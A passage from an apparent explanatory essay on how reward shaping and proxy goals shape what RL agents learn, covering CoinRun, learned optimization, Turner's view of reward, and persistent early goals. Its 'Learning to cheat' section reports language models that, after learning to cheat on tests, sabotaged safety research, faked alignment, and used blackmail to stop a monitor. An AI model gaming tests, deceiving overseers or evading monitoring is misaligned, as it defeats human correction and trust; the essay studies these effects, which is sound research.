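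Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed conflicts in about 10 percent of levels in two grid tasks and about 1 percent in a third. They also tested a remedy based on regret, the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has no regret when the goal is in cell 4 and a regret of 0.9 when it is in cell 0. A program that picks training levels for high regret would therefore keep choosing levels with the goal in cell 0.

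A policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret provably also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the same levels. In practice, the strongest version of the method worked even when conflicts made up only one in 100,000 of the program's starting levels. But that version was given the exact best achievable return for each level. With estimates instead, it did worse than ordinary training on one of the three tasks. The remedy also assumes that the reward is correct in the conflict levels, so it still depends on the first premise.

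### Goals inside the network

The CoinRun results show the agent's behaviour, but not the internal process that produced it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already raised the possibility that a trained network itself searches through possible actions and chooses among them by an internal objective. Training selects the network for its outputs, so this internal objective only has to produce good behaviour in the training environment.

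Hubinger and colleagues use "proxy alignment" to mean that an agent's internal objective is a proxy for the objective in its reward. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot tries to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot has the objective of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner and eventually starts collecting soil from a potted plant.

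They also suggest why training might favour a proxy. An agent that values only the final objective has to work out what leads to it in each situation, while an agent that values a good proxy can use that computation to find better plans. People, for instance, want food without first calculating how eating affects their chances of having children. More complex environments offer more proxies, and using a proxy in them saves more computation.

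Designers choose heuristic terms for these same qualities, since a good term is easy to observe, arrives often and usually accompanies success. An agent might therefore adopt it as a goal even if it has a tiny weight in the reward, or none. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because they turned up more often than rewards did.

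The main objection is that a network may have no internal objective, only a collection of habits. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the conditions for learned search are very poorly understood. The CoinRun agent gives the objection some support. It had an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted the return. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so no single objective explains both.

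Habits are enough to cause the failure. An agent with a habit of running right misses the coin, as does one that plans to reach the wall, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have shown any internal search. The difference between habit and planning matters more for how bad the failure can get. A robot that searches might find a plan that involves scattering the dust, while a robot with only a sweeping habit probably wouldn't.

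### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) questions whether a reward expresses a ranking at all. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which many of the experiments above used. In these methods, the reward determines how training changes the network, making some actions more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it there. This can happen without the robot wanting the reward or knowing that it exists.

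Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0.01 for a capture. On this view, training makes many small changes to the agent after captures and an occasional large one after a win, and the agent's priorities depend on which habits those changes build. The agent is never told that winning matters a hundred times as much. Turner calls reward shaping the most prominent exception to the usual view of reward as a statement of preferences, since designers add shaping terms only to help the agent learn.

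The strongest objection is that training keeps the behaviour that earns the most reward, so an agent trained for long enough should act as if it were maximising the reward, and should therefore put the terminal objective first as the reward does. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects earn as much reward as agents that seek the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly care about other things. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

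This reply works only while the reward and the features that accompany it occur together. When they occur separately in training, an agent that pursues the wrong one gets less reward, and training can select against that behavior. This is how placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels could change what the CoinRun agent learned. Turner left open whether language models are different. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so they could already be reasoning about how to get a reward, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

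### Early goals that persist

If rewards build habits, removing a heuristic term late in training may not remove what the agent learned from it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them with a different object, with each stage lasting 3 million steps. Afterwards they had 108 agents choose between two objects at a time, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

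The agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the goals did share a feature, such as being red, the agents put less value on the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

A designer who fades out a heuristic term could therefore get an agent that goes back to pursuing what the term rewarded when it has the chance. But the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only one object, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. The experiment shows that a preference can persist after its reward is removed, but it doesn't test whether the preference would persist if acting on it reduced reward during later training.

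It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape rather than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour.

### Learning to cheat

When the first premise fails, the damage may spread beyond the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic trained language models in programming environments where they could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was an "inoculation prompt" that told the models during training that cheating was acceptable.

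Jose and Stastny replicated the effect with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, including one where the model could frame a colleague and one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became clearly more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with one scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

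Both groups were rewarded for cheating, and only the explanation in the prompt differed. So the reward alone did not determine what the models learned, much as Turner's argument would suggest. The remedy is less certain than the effect, since Jose and Stastny note that another 2026 replication, by Golechha and co-authors, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

They also used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict how further training will change it.

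### What the guarantees cover

None of these experiments trained an agent on an explicit heuristic term and then tested it where that term conflicted with the objective, so they are only indirect evidence about such terms. But they do show a limit of the guarantees for combining rewards, which cover only optimal policies or measured returns in the training environment.

In the corridor with the goal always in cell 4, "go right" and "go to the goal" are both optimal. Potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, so it keeps "go right", the wrong rule, as well as "go to the goal". Under strict priority, the two rules tie on J, and they also tie on a heuristic term for steps to the right. Both rules meet any achievable floor on J. Choosing the reward by its results, as in the optimal reward problem, doesn't help either if the results come from the same corridor.

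Stockfish avoids part of this problem because it ranks forced mates above estimates at every move, even in new positions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design for learned agents, with a built-in search and a network trained to predict the objective, but they point out that the network's predictions are still uncertain outside the training data. The CoinRun critic, for example, learned to predict the return but assigned a high value to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, so an agent using it to guide a search would probably have run to the wall too.

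The most direct check is to build situations in which the heuristic and the objective conflict, keep some of them out of training, and measure J on those. If an agent follows the heuristic in 5 percent of such conflicts, 59 independent tests have about a 95 percent chance of detecting this at least once. If the agent passes, the result applies only to the kinds of conflict that the designer thought to include.
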